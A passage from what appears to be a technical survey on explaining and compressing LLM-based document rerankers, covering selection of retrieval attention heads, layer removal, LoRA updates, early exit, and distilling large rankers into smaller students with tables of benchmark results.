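Most heads serve other functions, and including their attention in the score mainly adds noise. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for heads that attend strongly to relevant text. Their method, QRHead, calculates each head's average attention to the known relevant documents for a small set of queries and keeps the heads with the highest averages. They used 70 examples from a test of chat assistants' long-term memory and kept 16 heads, or 32 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

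On 11 test sets, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 48.5 with all heads to 49.7. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained more, rising from 47.1 to 50.1, but it scored 51.9 when it wrote out the order. A newer method, *Re$^3$Rank*, conditions such heads on a chain of reasoning.

A head can attend strongly to the relevant document and even more strongly to an irrelevant one. Tran and colleagues designed their contrastive retrieval (CoRe) heads to avoid this. For each example, they compare a head's attention to the relevant document d⁺ with its attention to the distractors, which are irrelevant documents that look relevant:

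$$S(h)=\frac{e^{m_h(d^+)/t}}{e^{m_h(d^+)/t}+\sum_i e^{m_h(d_i^-)/t}}$$

This is the same form as the fraction in RankLLaMA's training loss, except for the temperature t, which sets how much small differences in attention count. Here it only selects heads, and the model's weights stay the same. With one distractor and t = 0.1, two invented heads would score as follows:

| | Attention to relevant document | Attention to distractor | QRHead score | CoRe score |
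|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Head Y | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

QRHead prefers X, which would rank the distractor first, and CoRe prefers Y.

Tran and colleagues averaged each head's CoRe score over 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 distractors, and kept the top eight heads. The search took less than an hour on one GPU. They then reranked the top 40 documents from a small neural retriever on 15 BEIR test sets, using eight heads each for CoRe and QRHead.

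| Model | Retriever's order | All heads | QRHead | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Using all 1,024 of Llama's heads improved the retriever's order by only 1.1 points, while using just the eight CoRe heads improved it by 3.0. With a stronger retriever, whose own order scored 55.4, using all heads lowered the score to 53.3, while using the CoRe heads raised it to 56.0.

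Choosing fewer heads also makes the method less sensitive to irrelevant properties of the input. Shuffling the documents lowered performance by 2.1 points with all heads and by 1.0 with the CoRe heads. On the queries with short relevant documents, the CoRe heads ranked the relevant document ahead in 58% of cases even without the "N/A" correction, and 69% with it.

Accuracy on Natural Questions peaked with four heads in Llama and nine in Mistral. The temperature matters more than Tran and colleagues suggest. They chose 0.1 for Llama and 0.001 for Mistral using separate data. At 0.1, Mistral averages 48.8, no better than with QRHead.

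### The eight heads in Llama

The eight heads are L8H11, L13H1, L13H13, L13H18, L13H21, L14H13, L14H20 and L14H31. Three of them, L13H1, L13H18 and L14H13, are also QRHead's top three. None of the eight is among the top eight heads for copying words from the prompt into an answer, so finding a relevant passage and repeating its words seem to rely on different heads.

L8H11 is also one of the three heads that Liu and colleagues found to have the largest effects at the query's tokens, assuming both groups number layers and heads from zero. If sets of eight and three heads were drawn at random from 1,024, they would overlap about 2% of the time. The agreement is encouraging because Liu and colleagues found the head by patching activations rather than measuring attention.

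Tran and colleagues prove that a sample of N examples identifies the true top heads with a probability of at least

$$1-2|H|\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

where |H| is the number of heads and Δ is the gap in score between the last head selected and the first one rejected. In practice the formula guarantees nothing here. They report gaps of 0.0004 to 0.006 between the eighth and ninth heads, and even at 0.006 the formula requires about 590,000 examples for 95% certainty.

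The experiments are better evidence that the choice of heads is stable. In Llama, the sets of eight heads chosen using two separate samples of 1,000 questions shared 7.3 heads on average, and when a head changed, its scores correlated at 0.80 with those of its replacement. Choosing the heads using questions about medicine, science or finance, or using claims to be fact-checked, changed the BEIR average by at most 0.3 points.

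Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same method in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*. They tested it on 11 BEIR sets with BM25's top 200 documents, and on BRIGHT with the top 100. Their own method, RouteHead, uses a small trained network to choose the heads for each query.

| Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 38.4 | 13.7 |
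| All heads | 48.5 | 16.2 |
| QRHead | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| CoRe | 47.5 | 19.5 |
| RouteHead | 50.5 | 19.8 |

On BEIR, CoRe did worse here than using every head. The reason is unclear because the test sets, retriever and number of candidates all differed from the original experiment. MiniLM, a small cross-encoder trained to rank, scored 48.0 on the same BEIR sets, about as well as ranking by the attention of a model more than 200 times its size that was not trained to rank.

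Choosing heads for each query improved on the best fixed set by 0.5 points on BEIR and 0.3 on BRIGHT. For anyone who wants an explanation, that gain is too small to justify replacing a fixed list of heads with a second network that also needs explaining.

### Training the selected heads

*HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention scores also have trouble separating documents in the middle of a long list, where many receive almost the same attention. *ReAttn* (2026) describes two related faults: attention concentrates in a few places and favours documents that share words with the query. For the false claim "Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush", ICR's top result was an article about Miss Beazley, a dog that belonged to George W. and Laura Bush.

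HeadRank starts from the CoRe score but gives lower scores to heads that spread their attention widely:

$$\Phi(h)=S(h)\left(1-\lambda\frac{H(h)}{\log L}\right)$$

H is the entropy of the head's attention, which is highest when every token gets an equal share, L is the number of tokens in the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a head with a CoRe score of 0.8 and 90% of the maximum entropy falls to 0.44. A head with a score of 0.7 and 30% of the maximum falls only to 0.60, so it ranks above the first.

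After choosing eight heads, Wang and colleagues train the model so that these heads give more attention to the better document in each pair. The pairs come from 211 MS MARCO queries, and the two documents in each pair have adjacent relevance grades, such as 3 and 2, because those are the hardest to tell apart. Another part of the loss spreads out the scores in the middle of the list, and a penalty keeps the scores close to the original model's. Because training changes which heads are most useful, the researchers then choose the heads again.

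For Qwen3 4B, the average over 11 test sets rose from 44.3 with CoRe to 46.7 with HeadRank. Most of the gain came from DL19 and DL20, which draw on MS MARCO, as the training queries do. On the other nine sets, the average rose only from 42.2 to 43.3. QRHead and CoRe find heads that already carry a relevance signal, whereas HeadRank changes the weights to strengthen that signal, so its trained heads are evidence about a new ranker rather than the original model.

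### Removing layers

Llama's layers run from 0 to 31, and its highest CoRe head is in layer 14. Later layers can't affect attention in earlier ones, so removing layers 15 to 31 leaves the scores exactly the same. Tran and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy after removing the last half of the layers from Llama and Mistral, which cut memory use by about 40% and running time by 20%. The Llama result follows from the position of its CoRe heads, but the Mistral result is more informative because removing the upper half also removes two of its eight CoRe heads, in layers 16 and 18.

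Choosing whole layers is a cruder alternative to choosing heads. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues ranked documents with each layer's attention separately and found that accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. Their method, Selective-ICR, takes each model's best layer on DL19 and DL20 and adds the three neighbouring layers on the side nearer the middle of the network. They tested these four-layer blocks on nine BEIR sets.

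| Model | Layers used | All layers | Four layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15–18 of 0–31 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–16 of 0–31 | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10–13 of 0–27 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18–21 of 0–35 | 44.9 | 47.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18–21 of 0–35 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 45.7 |

In the four larger models, using four layers matches or beats using all layers, and stopping after those four reduces the model's running time by 36 to 52%. In the 0.6B model, four layers do slightly worse than all layers, and the best single layer does much worse. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the position of the signal depends more on the task in small models.

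They also call the peak in the middle an intrinsic property of this kind of model. Five models from three families is a rather small sample for that claim, though the pattern held on most of BRIGHT. The main exception was a set of questions about Pony, a rare programming language, where earlier layers worked better.

For Llama, Selective-ICR uses layers 15 to 18, which contain none of the CoRe heads, and its best single layer is 18. Layer 13 has four of the eight CoRe heads, but a layer's score averages over all 32 of its heads, so a layer with many fairly useful heads can beat one with a few excellent heads. The relevance signal seems to be available in several parts of the model, so a good score from one set of heads or layers doesn't show that the others are unimportant.

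### The fine-tuning update

The methods above use general language models. For a fine-tuned ranker such as RankLLaMA, one can try the smaller task of explaining only the LoRA update.

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Its MLPs have three matrices ("up", "gate" and "down") of 4,096 by 11,008 or the reverse. A rank-32 update to all of them has

$$32\times 32\times\left[4\,(4096+4096)+3\,(4096+11008)\right]\approx 80\text{ million}$$

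numbers, where one 32 is the rank and the other the number of layers. That is about 1.2% of the model, but still more than twice the size of MiniLM.

The update may not need to be that large. Nijasure and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on MS MARCO at ranks 1, 2, 8 and 32. On DL19, Llama scored 75.1 at rank 1 and 73.8 at rank 32. Mistral scored 72.8 at rank 1 but only 57.9 at rank 2, so single training runs vary too much to show which rank is best.

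At rank 1, the update to Llama 2 7B would have only 2.5 million numbers. It would also be easier to interpret, because the change to each of the 224 updated matrices would involve just one input direction and one output direction. The output direction would be added in proportion to how strongly the input direction is present. Nijasure and colleagues did not try to interpret these pairs of directions.

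To test which parts of the update matter, they trained rank-8 updates to attention and MLPs together, then set either the attention updates or the MLP updates to zero. The table gives NDCG@10 on DL19.

| Updates left in place | Llama | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| MLPs only | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.6 |
| Attention only | 59.9 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Both | 76.6 | 68.9 | 75.7 |

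Training only the MLP updates from the start gave Llama a score of 75.0, or 98% of the result with both MLP and attention updates, so the MLPs can learn nearly all of the task without attention updates. But removing the attention updates from a ranker trained with both lowers its score to 43.4, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how much of that ranker's learning is in its MLPs. Anyone explaining RankLLaMA's update would have to check which matrices it changes before leaving out the attention heads.

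In the Llama ranker with only MLP updates, keeping only the updates in layers 5 to 15 gave a score of 66.8. About a third of the layers therefore account for 85% of the improvement over the original model. All eight CoRe heads are in these layers, although they were found in a Llama that had not been trained as a ranker. Pythia depends more on its first layers. Layers 5 to 15 alone gave 59.0, and adding layers 0 to 4 raised the score to 74.6.

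### Early exit and pruning

Early exit stops a model at a middle layer and takes its answer from there. *miniReranker* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on rankers that answer "yes" or "no" for each candidate image, video or scanned document. When the answer was read from each layer in turn, accuracy reached about 95% of its final value before 60% of the model's depth. After fine-tuning, a 2-billion-parameter model that stopped after 16 of its 28 layers kept 99% of the full model's accuracy.

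They also tested whether information can pass directly from the first text to the last token, which Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama had left open. When they blocked attention from the last token to the first text, accuracy barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.0. When they blocked attention between the query and the document instead, it fell to 5.5, no better than guessing. In this model, information from the first text has to pass into the second before the last token can use it. Most of this transfer happens in a limited range of layers, and allowing it only from layer 8 to the exit at layer 16 reduced accuracy only slightly.

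Removing attention can do far more damage in dense retrievers, which turn each text into one vector independently of the other text. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) removed attention or MLP parts from the layers where those parts changed the vectors' direction least. They tried this on a finished retriever, E5-Mistral, and on the general model Mistral 7B before training it for retrieval. The scores are averages over 13 BEIR datasets.

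| Removed | Parameters left | Finished retriever | Trained after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 billion | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention parts | 6.8 billion | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention parts | 6.4 billion | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 MLPs | 5.7 billion | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 MLPs | 4.3 billion | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole layers | 3.6 billion | 12.9 | 52.6 |

Removing half the attention layers from a trained retriever makes it useless, but a model trained without them loses only 2.4 points, so the task can mostly be done without those layers. An engineer who wants a smaller retriever can remove 16 MLPs and train what remains, which cuts 39% of the parameters and loses 0.8 points. This approach can't be used to explain the original retriever, because the retrained model may work differently.

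Newer language models may also have fewer layers they can skip. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated how many layers a model could skip with little loss of accuracy if it knew its final output in advance. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model was an exception to the trend and could skip 7.3%.

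These measurements concern text generation, where a middle layer must predict the same next word as the last layer. Attention-based ranking needs only a relevance signal, which may be complete long before the model can predict the next word. Qwen3 8B could skip just 0.1% of its layers in the generation test, yet it ranked better with four middle layers than with all 36. The results of Wei and colleagues therefore give more reason for caution about rankers that take a "yes" or "no" from a middle layer without further training than about attention-based rankers.

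### What the eight heads leave unexplained

There are only eight CoRe heads, so anyone can check which words in a document they attend to. This helps to find mistakes such as the article about the dog, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular word. For the query about the maker of the iPhone, a head can pick out "Apple" only if earlier layers have already connected Apple with the iPhone.

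A head's attention depends on its "query" and "key" matrices, which for the eight heads contain 8.4 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model. But the vectors that those matrices multiply in layer 14 come from the embedding table and 14 full layers, which have about 3.6 billion parameters in total. All the heads in those layers still run, even though the score doesn't use their attention directly. The reduced ranker is less than half the size of the original model, but still about 100 times the size of MiniLM.

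It is also uncertain whether the heads explain how Llama ranks when asked directly. The studies judge the attention scores against human relevance labels, not against the model's own answers. On DL20, the 12-point gap between attention from all heads and the written order means the two rankings must often differ. One could compute Kendall's tau between the CoRe order and the order from Llama's yes/no answers, then ablate the eight heads and see whether those answers get worse. In the closest existing test, Zhang and colleagues disabled QRHead's top 32 heads in Llama, and the model almost completely lost the ability to find a single fact hidden in a long text. This shows the heads matter for finding information, but the test didn't involve ranking.

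The short list makes further tracing practical. Pairing each of the eight heads with every head in a lower layer gives 3,264 pairs, compared with 507,904 in the whole model. Path patching all 3,264 on 100 prompts would take about 650,000 patched runs, or nine hours at 20 runs a second, though prompts with many documents would take longer. In MiniLM, similar tracing led to a simple formula. L8H11 would be a good place to start in Llama, since it has the fewest layers beneath it.

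## Distilling a large ranker into a smaller one

Even a Llama reduced to eight ranking heads keeps billions of parameters. Distillation replaces the large model with a much smaller one. The large ranker, called the teacher, ranks the candidates for thousands of queries, and the smaller model, called the student, learns to reproduce those rankings. Training needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be a commercial model. But unlike the readable surrogates fitted to ColBERT, the student is also a neural network, and its parameters are no easier to read than the teacher's.

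### The teacher and its training lists

A powerful teacher can be expensive. Gruber cites a cost of $0.596 per query for GPT-4 to write out a ranking, or about $6,000 for 10,000 queries. In *Rank-DistiLLM*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) instead used RankZephyr, an open listwise ranker with 7 billion parameters, to reorder 100 passages for each of 10,000 MS MARCO queries. They then trained cross-encoders with 110 and 330 million parameters on the resulting rankings.

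MS MARCO already has human labels, but most queries have only one labelled passage, and the collection sometimes contains a better passage that nobody labelled. A large ranker used as a teacher orders every passage in the candidate list, including those without human labels.

The lists should include hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that look relevant. A student trained on lists from the neural retriever ColBERTv2 scored an NDCG@10 of 0.720 on DL19, while one trained on lists from BM25 scored 0.672, even though both reranked BM25's candidates in the test. Many of BM25's passages probably just share words with the query and are easy to reject. Accuracy peaked with 50 passages per query and fell slightly with 100.

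Teachers can also be unreliable further down the list. In *SPD*, Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to order 50 items, but it typically stopped after naming 21 to 27. The researchers added the missing items in input order. With lists of 100, this filler made up about 84% of each training target, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned to reproduce it. The student's AUC, the average share of irrelevant items that it placed below the relevant one, was 0.511, about the same as guessing. A student trained only on the teacher's top ten reached 0.814, compared with 0.712 for the teacher.

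### Scores or orders

The student can learn from the teacher's scores or from the order in which the teacher ranks documents. Scores contain more information because they also show how far apart two documents are, and a system with a relevance cutoff needs this information. But *RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for ranking distillation, warns that teacher scores are loosely constrained and hard to reproduce. In RankLLaMA, for example, only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If the teacher writes out a ranked list without scores, the student can learn only from the order.

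A common method is to divide the scores by a temperature and then turn them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, scores of 10, 5 and 4 become 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, so the student learns little beyond which document comes first. At a temperature of 4, they become 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, so the student also learns the order of the other two documents.

For orders, the usual loss is RankNet, which is pairwise. Number the passages in the teacher's order and let sᵢ be the student's score for passage i. Then

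$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RankNet}}=\sum_{i<j}\ln\left(1+e^{s_j-s_i}\right)$$

Each term is small when the student scores the teacher's higher passage well above the lower one. Schlatt and colleagues also tried a listwise loss, ADR-MSE, which estimates each passage's rank from the student's scores and compares it with the teacher's rank:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADR-MSE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(i-\hat{\pi}_i)^2}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \hat{\pi}_i=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}}$$

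The estimated rank is a smooth count of how many passages score higher, and the logarithm gives the top of the list more weight, as in NDCG.

Suppose the teacher's order is A, B, C and the student scores them 1, 2 and 0, which wrongly puts B first. The three RankNet terms are 1.31 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0.13 for B and C, for a total of 1.75. The estimated ranks are 2.00, 1.39 and 2.61, which gives an ADR-MSE of 0.44. If the student swaps its scores for A and B, the RankNet loss falls to 0.75 and the ADR-MSE to 0.08.

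The choice of loss made little difference. Students trained with ADR-MSE scored 0.001 to 0.002 lower in NDCG@10 than those trained with RankNet, and Schlatt and colleagues concluded that listwise losses are currently unnecessary for this kind of distillation.

### From BERT students to GPT-4's orderings

In *Understanding BERT Rankers Under Distillation*, Gao, Dai and Callan (2020) distilled a 12-layer BERT ranker into students with six and four layers. They measured average reciprocal rank on MS MARCO. A query's reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. The teacher scored 0.353. Students that started from random weights and learned only from the ranker scored 0.338 with six layers and 0.329 with four. Students that had first learned general language from the original BERT scored 0.360 and 0.350. Ranking well evidently requires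 knowledge of language that is hard to learn from rankings alone.

The four-layer student took 0.33 seconds to reorder 1,000 passages, compared with 2.97 seconds for the teacher. Gao and colleagues count it as no worse than BERT, allowing for a loss of up to 3%. But its NDCG@10 on DL19 was 2.9% lower, and the 43 queries in that test set are too few to distinguish a 2.9% loss from a 3% loss.

The next students were themselves large. RankVicuna, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on GPT-3.5's orderings of passages for 100,000 MS MARCO queries. Pandit and colleagues report that it still ranked worse than GPT-4. RankZephyr was also trained on GPT-4's orderings, and it closed the gap with GPT-4. Schlatt and colleagues then used RankZephyr as a teacher, so they were distilling a student of GPT-4. The table gives NDCG@10 for BM25's top 100 passages.

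| Ranker | Parameters | DL19 | DL20 | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 2 | 0.480 | 0.494 | – |
| Cross-encoder, human labels only | 110 million | 0.687 | 0.698 | 0.14 |
| Same cross-encoder, distilled | 110 million | 0.720 | 0.711 | 0.14 |
| Larger cross-encoder, distilled | 330 million | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.22 |
| RankZephyr | 7 billion | 0.719 | 0.720 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4, written order | Not published | 0.713 | 0.713 | 20.2 |

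On ordinary web queries, a student with 110 million parameters performs about as well as its teacher and GPT-4. Distillation explains only part of this result, because the same model trained on human labels alone was already close, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. On 13 other collections, the 330-million-parameter student did only slightly worse than RankZephyr. Schlatt and colleagues did not test on BRIGHT, where MiniLM makes BM25's ranking worse.

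### Feedback on the student's own ranking

With a fixed set of teacher orders, the student gets no feedback on the particular mistakes it makes as training goes on. On-policy distillation adds this by having the teacher respond to the student's current output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRank*, adapted it to students that rank a whole list in one run. Such a student reads the query and up to 100 labelled documents, and a document's score is the logit of its label as the first token of the answer. One step of training works like this:

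1. Sort the documents by the student's scores and keep the top few.
2. Give the teacher the query and these documents, with the student's ranking filled in as if the teacher had written it.
3. At each position in that ranking, record the teacher's probabilities for which remaining document should come next.
4. Turn the student's scores for the same remaining documents into probabilities, and penalise the difference.

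With p for the student's probabilities, q for the teacher's and R for the documents that remain, the penalty at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

$$\ell=\sum_{i\in R}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the student's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Once A is in first place, the student's probabilities are 0.73 for B and 0.27 for C. If the teacher's are 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.2) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.8), or about 0.65. Training then lowers B's score relative to C's.

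Wu and colleagues added this penalty to a weighted RankNet loss and trained on 10,000 MS MARCO queries and 6,000 synthetic queries that require reasoning. The main teacher was Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters. The table gives NDCG@10, multiplied by 100. The retriever was BM25 for TREC DL and BEIR, and a neural model for the other two.

| | TREC DL (2019–23) | BEIR (7 sets) | BRIGHT | R2MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
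| Retriever's order | 39.3 | 43.7 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 27B teacher | 63.0 | 57.3 | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| 1.7B student | 63.9 | 56.7 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| 4B student | 64.3 | 57.6 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| 8B student | 64.3 | 58.0 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| 8B model before training | 47.2 | 47.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 |

On TREC DL, 1.7 billion parameters are enough for a student to beat this teacher, and on BEIR, 4 billion are enough. No student matches the teacher on BRIGHT or on the medical queries of R2MED, where the smallest trails by 8.2 points. TREC DL uses the same kind of passages as most of the training queries, while R2MED is outside the training data. The students therefore seem to have learned the teacher's behaviour on familiar material better than its general ability.

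Most of the gain came from training on ordinary fixed orders. RankNet alone raised the 8B model from 47.2 to 63.4 on TREC DL, and the on-policy penalty added 0.9. This small addition is probably real, since it appeared with three random seeds and on all four benchmarks. None of the four alternatives that Wu and colleagues tried, including matching the teacher's first-token probabilities, helped on all four benchmarks.

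A capable teacher and a moderately sized student don't guarantee good results. The 0.6-billion-parameter student that Laftchiev and colleagues trained on rankings from Qwen3-32B scored 0.544 on DL19 and 0.540 on DL20, while its teacher scored 0.622 and 0.598. The student's scores are well below those of the much smaller cross-encoders of Schlatt and colleagues, whose teacher had been trained to rank.

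### Equal accuracy, different rankings

These comparisons use human labels, so, like the alignment figure for MiniLM's formula, they can miss large differences between the teacher's and student's rankings. Suppose only one of ten documents is relevant, and both rankers put it first, but the student reverses the teacher's order for the other nine. Both rankings have an NDCG of 1. Of the 45 pairs of documents, the rankers agree on the 9 that include the relevant document and disagree on the other 36, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. If a chatbot reads the top five documents, switching from the teacher to the student would change four of them.

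A student that beats its teacher must differ from it, because a perfect copy would make the same mistakes. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed this with image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. They trained a network to copy another of the same design, so the student was large enough to match its teacher. With more training images, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate on the test images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that such students never agreed with their teachers completely, although those that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation.

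For rankers, the clearest measurement comes from Laftchiev and colleagues, who compared their student with its teacher, Qwen3-32B, on lists of 50 items. Almost every list had one relevant item. They computed tau only for the items the teacher named, because the filler would have inflated it.

| | Beauty products | MS MARCO, neural retriever | Quora questions | MS MARCO, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
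| Teacher's AUC | 0.629 | 0.737 | 0.961 | 0.786 |
| Student's AUC | 0.635 | 0.709 | 0.945 | 0.769 |
| Tau, student and teacher | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Tau, input order and teacher | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The student's AUC is within 0.03 of the teacher's everywhere, but the two rank 27 to 32% of pairs in opposite orders. *Dual-Rerank* (2026), a study of an industrial reranker, calls this share the ranking flip rate and finds that it can rise even as the student's pointwise training loss converges.

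Part of the disagreement may come from the teacher's inconsistency. The candidates came in random order, but the teacher's ranking still correlated with that order. When they were reshuffled, the teacher's new ranking had a tau of only 0.08 to 0.17 with its old one. These tau values seem to include the filler, so they exaggerate the problem, but a student can't be expected to reproduce an order that the teacher doesn't reproduce itself. Laftchiev and colleagues suggest that training on many lists averages out such errors, which would help explain how students outperform their teachers.

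High agreement would also need a control, since two accurate rankers will agree on many pairs even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues propose training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first does, the agreement reflects general accuracy rather than copying. Wu and colleagues trained students of the same three sizes from each of three teachers, so their models would be well suited to this test.

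### Students that write reasons

Some student models learn to explain their judgments in words. In *ExaRanker*, Ferraretto, Laitz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write explanations for 30,000 query-passage pairs. Each prompt included the correct label, so GPT-3.5 was justifying a given answer. They then trained T5-base, a small language model, to output "true" or "false" followed by an explanation.

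The ranking score comes from the probability of that first word. The model produces each word from the input and the words before it, so the explanation that follows can't affect the score. The researchers left it out when ranking. For the query "what medium do radio waves travel through", ExaRanker rejected a passage saying that electromagnetic waves can travel through empty space. Its explanation was that the question is about radio waves and the passage is about electromagnetic waves. This could well be the reason for the mistake, but the model wrote it after making the judgment.

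Ferraretto and colleagues aimed to make training more efficient. They explicitly don't claim to have made the ranker interpretable, and they did not check whether the explanations were correct. With 5,000 relevant examples, learning to write explanations raised the average NDCG@10 on six BEIR sets from 0.438 to 0.464. The gain shrank to 0.008 with 15,000 examples and disappeared for a model that had already learned from 400,000.

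They also tried putting the explanation before the label, where it could affect the score, but NDCG@10 on DL20 fell from 0.680 to 0.584. The researchers attribute the drop to the difficulty of getting a good score out of a longer output, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning first is harmful. Still, in the more accurate version of ExaRanker, the explanation comes after the label and can't affect the score.

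In *Reason-to-Rank*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. GPT-4 ordered the documents and wrote two kinds of reasons, one about how each document answers the query and one about why it ranks above or below others. The student learned the order and the reasons together, and scored an NDCG@5 of 75.4 on DL19 and 72.4 on DL20. Without reasons in training, it scored 1.4 to 2.2 points lower, with 73.2 to 73.8 on DL19 and 70.8 to 71.0 on DL20, depending on the loss function. With only the first kind of reason, it scored 70.1 on DL20, which is worse than with none.

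These gains show that reasons can be useful training material, but the student could benefit from them without basing its ranking on the reasons it writes. Ji and colleagues evaluated the reasons only by how many words and phrases they shared with GPT-4's, and acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the reasons are correct or helpful. In one of their examples, the reason may be wrong. Two of the passages printed for the query "what is alexa skills kit?" are almost identical. The reason given for ranking one above the other is that it is more detailed and includes examples of companies that use the kit. The printed text has no such examples, although the researchers may have shortened it.

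A better test would be to edit the reasons. If a model writes its reasons before its ranking, researchers can replace "gives the exact dosage" with "doesn't mention the dosage", let the model continue from there, and see whether the document drops in the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, the reason probably had little effect on it.

Removing the reasoning at ranking time is a cruder test, and several rankers do fine without it. Laftchiev and colleagues ran a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher on a company's own data with and without a written chain of reasoning. The AUC was 0.591 both times, and leaving out the reasoning cut the time per list from 1.8 seconds to 0.09. But that AUC is close to chance, so there was little accuracy to lose. Wu and colleagues' results on BRIGHT are more convincing because its queries are supposed to require reasoning. One of their other teachers, ReasonRank-32B,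 was built for such queries and scored 34.8. Its 4B and 8B students, which write nothing before they rank, scored 35.7 and 36.1. The students may still do some of the same reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

### Reverse-engineering the student

Distillation could still contribute to an explanation if researchers distil first and then analyze the student's internal workings. The 110-million-parameter cross-encoder has as many layers and heads as MiniLM, so path patching would involve about one fiftieth as many pairs of heads as in a 7-billion-parameter teacher such as RankZephyr. The student is also pointwise, so an explanation doesn't have to account for the other candidates or their order.

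Nobody appears to have followed this route from a large language model to a formula, but the steps are clear enough:

1. Train the student on the teacher's orders for a wide range of queries, not only web searches.
2. Measure tau between the two within each held-out query, and compare it with the teacher's agreement with itself on reshuffled lists.
3. Trace the student's heads and fit a formula to its scores, as Lu and colleagues did for MiniLM.
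4. Use the formula to predict how specific changes to a document will affect its rank, then make those changes and run the teacher.

Errors add up along the way. Suppose that for some list the student's order has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the teacher's, and the formula's order has one of 0.76 with the student's, the median that Lu and colleagues reached. If a and b are the two correlations, the correlation between the formula and the teacher can be anywhere in the range

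$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

which here runs from 0.40 to 0.97. The formula therefore has to be compared with the teacher directly. It may also be harder to find than it was for MiniLM, since this student is the size of monoBERT, whose important components are less stable across datasets.

If all this worked, it would give a readable account of part of the teacher's behaviour, with predictions anyone could test by running the teacher. It would explain much less about how the teacher arrives at its rankings. Even within GPT-2, very different circuits can do the same job, so a student with a different design and far fewer parameters could easily use another method. Gao and colleagues partly guarded against this by training their students to match the teacher's attention patterns as well as its outputs. Attention patterns are easier to match when both models belong to the same family, and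 even then the MLPs can still differ.

The student is also least informative where the teacher is most unusual. On R2MED, the 1.7B student achieves only 63% of its teacher's improvement over the retriever, and tracing the student can't reveal what produces the rest. Nor can it reveal how the teacher uses facts the student never learned, such as who makes the iPhone. Comparing the two models' rankings would help locate these cases. The queries to study directly in the teacher are those on which the models disagree and the teacher's ranking stays consistent after the documents are reshuffled.
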